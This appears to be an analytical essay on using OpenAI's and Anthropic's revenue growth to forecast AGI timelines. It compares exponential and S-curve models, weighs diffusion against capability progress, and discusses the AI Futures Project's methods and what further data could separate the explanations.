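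The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew by 370% in 2025. It has since doubled slightly more than twice, so the rule predicts that growth should now be about 90% to 165% a year. Growth over the first ten months of 2026 was far higher, about 490% annualized, but from August to October it was only about 150% to 180%, close to what the milder version of the rule predicts.

A few months of data don't show that the AI companies have started to behave like ordinary software companies, but long forecasts depend heavily on whether growth slows as revenue rises. If growth is now 165% a year and falls by a third with every doubling of revenue, the two companies' revenue will reach $1 trillion in 2029 and $100 trillion in about 2070. With steady 4.1-fold annual growth, it would reach $100 trillion in 2031.

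The usual reply is that ordinary software companies find one successful product and sell it to everyone who wants it, while AI developers keep releasing products that can do more. ICONIQ's companies are also a poor comparison group because they start at $50 million in revenue, and none has grown this fast with revenue in the tens of billions.

It is also unclear how much revenue would indicate AGI. Larsen's range runs from $100 billion to $10 trillion, a factor of 100. If revenue grows 10-fold a year, it crosses that range in two years, but threefold growth takes more than four years and twofold growth nearly seven. The uncertain threshold has little effect on the forecast only if growth stays very fast.

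High revenue doesn't require general intelligence either. Walmart takes in about $700 billion a year. AI systems only a little better than today's might earn trillions if they had ten years to spread through engineering, medicine and law, even if they couldn't do skilled manual work. Some people who take Larsen's argument seriously accept this and limit the claim to the next few years. If a developer reached $10 trillion by 2029, slightly improved versions of current models wouldn't have had enough time to spread that far, so the models would have to be much better.

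Anthropic's growth is also a bad guide to the industry's because some of it may have come from OpenAI's potential customers. Early in 2026, Epoch AI projected that Anthropic's revenue could pass OpenAI's around the middle of the year if Anthropic kept growing about 10-fold a year and OpenAI 3.4-fold. Anthropic passed OpenAI by early April. But if the same rates continued to the end of 2028, Anthropic's revenue would reach about $9 trillion and OpenAI's about $0.8 trillion. Two companies with such similar products are unlikely to differ that much in revenue.

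The two companies' combined growth is a safer basis for the forecast. At the 4.7-fold rate of 2025, a company that started with $10 billion would reach $100 billion in mid-2027 and $10 trillion in mid-2030. Larsen's window would last three years instead of two and end 18 months later.

### Why some forecasters still use revenue

Revenue is harder for developers to game than benchmarks are. A company can tune a model to a public test, as some probably did with GDPval, but raising revenue requires persuading customers to pay. Discounts, generous accounting and sales to investors can inflate revenue, but not enough to produce a hundredfold increase.

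Revenue is hard to game, but it can still be a poor measure of AI capability. In the AI Futures Project's comment section, readers of its August 2026 forecast objected that a developer can sell more of the same AI without getting closer to automating human work. They also pointed out that competition can hold revenue down while capability rises, if developers with equally good models undercut one another.

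The forecast itself used revenue in a more careful way. Instead of assuming steady growth over time, AI Futures Project linked the leading developer's revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Revenue had risen 10-fold for every 15 points on the index, which can be written as:

future revenue = current revenue × 10^(points gained / 15)

The index was rising by about 15 points a year. If a chip shortage slowed that to 10 points, the formula would give revenue growth of 4.6-fold a year instead of 10-fold. A forecast based on the calendar alone would miss the slowdown. The group expected some slowing anyway and used a current growth rate of 5- to 7-fold a year.

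The formula assumes that a given gain in capability always multiplies revenue by the same factor. This can't be tested with past data, because capability, the number of customers and familiarity with AI all rose together. If revenue grew partly because more firms heard about coding agents, the formula overstates the effect of capability on revenue.

The AI Futures Project gave more weight to its estimates of how much AI speeds up programming than to revenue, because the point at which AI can replace a company's programmers is clearer in terms of speedup than in dollars. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues no longer listed revenue among their methods (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They relied mainly on METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as in the past, and forecast that AI would likely surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027 if nobody deliberately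 slowed development.

### Growth from progress and growth from diffusion

You and Bye think future revenue depends on how much of the growth comes from progress, meaning better models, and how much from diffusion. Diffusion usually slows after a few years, because most of the people who want a product eventually have it. Growth from progress can continue as long as the models keep getting better at things customers will pay for.

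Revenue forecasts are easy to confuse with forecasts made from revenue because AI adoption keeps spreading after models stop improving. You and Bye argue that if combined revenue passes $300 billion by August 2027 and capability then stops improving, AI will still become a trillion-dollar industry. Revenue could therefore grow rapidly in 2028 even if models hadn't improved for a year.

Diffusion tends to follow an S-curve, which rises slowly at first, then quickly, and finally levels off at a ceiling. A common formula is:

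revenue after *t* years = *K* / (1 + (*K* / *R* − 1) × *g*^(−*t*))

Here *R* is the starting revenue, *K* is the ceiling and *g* is the yearly growth factor when revenue is far below the ceiling. The table compares two S-curves and an exponential curve. All three start at $10 billion with a growth factor of 4.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve, $2 trillion ceiling | S-curve, $500 billion ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
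| 0 | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| 1 | $40 billion | $39 billion | $38 billion |
| 2 | $160 billion | $149 billion | $123 billion |
| 3 | $640 billion | $487 billion | $283 billion |
| 5 | $10,240 billion | $1,675 billion | $477 billion |

After two years, the lowest figure is 23% below the highest. Epoch AI allows for errors of about 30% in reported run rates, so an analyst could not tell from two years of press reports which curve the industry was following. Three years later, the highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest.

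Growth rates don't give much warning of a plateau either. If revenue follows an S-curve with an initial doubling time of 6 months, the doubling time is still only 6.7 months when revenue reaches 10% of its ceiling. A summer lull or a popular new model could easily hide a change that small.

Even a clear slowdown in revenue growth can mislead forecasters. OpenAI's growth fell from 13.8-fold a year during 2023 to 3.2-fold a year afterwards. An analyst who fitted a single S-curve to those two rates would have concluded that OpenAI was already more than halfway to a ceiling of $3 billion to $4 billion, but its run rate is now about $50 billion.

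You and Bye's explanation for histories like this is a series of S-curves stacked on top of one another. ChatGPT started one wave of spending, and coding agents started another as the first was slowing. If each wave is 10 times as large as the one before and arrives 18 months later, total revenue grows about 4.6-fold a year, even though each wave levels off. The total looks like steady exponential growth until a new wave fails to arrive.

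This picture fits the record well, but almost any revenue history can be divided into waves afterwards. To predict anything with it, forecasters would have to say beforehand roughly when the next wave will start and which ability will start it, such as completing large software projects or automating office work beyond programming.

### Telling the explanations apart

Another year of revenue data would help distinguish between some of the possibilities. The combined doubling time lengthened from 5.4 months in 2025 to eight or nine months after August 2026. If revenue is following a single S-curve, this slowdown implies a ceiling of about $360 billion, and revenue would reach about $260 billion by October 2027. At the 2025 growth rate, it would exceed $600 billion by then. Revenue near $600 billion would rule out such a low ceiling, but revenue near $260 billion could mean either saturation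 or a gap between two waves of growth.

Revenue by type of work would help distinguish a saturating AI market from the start of a new wave. Spending on coding agents should level off in either case, but in a new wave, spending on office agents should also grow quickly from a small base at the same time. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes these figures.

Data on spending by long-standing customers would be just as useful. A software company that gave agents to all its programmers in early 2026 has little room left for diffusion, apart from its programmers learning to use them more. If its spending jumps each time a better model comes out, progress is probably the cause. If most growth comes from firms that have just started buying, diffusion is the better explanation.

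Interruptions in access to a model are the closest thing to an experiment. Anthropic's run rate kept rising quickly between May and July 2026 even though customers couldn't use Fable 5 for 19 days in June, so growth over those months evidently didn't depend on its best model being available every day. Daily sales figures for June would show whether customers spent less while they had to use Opus 4.8 or moved the same work to it.
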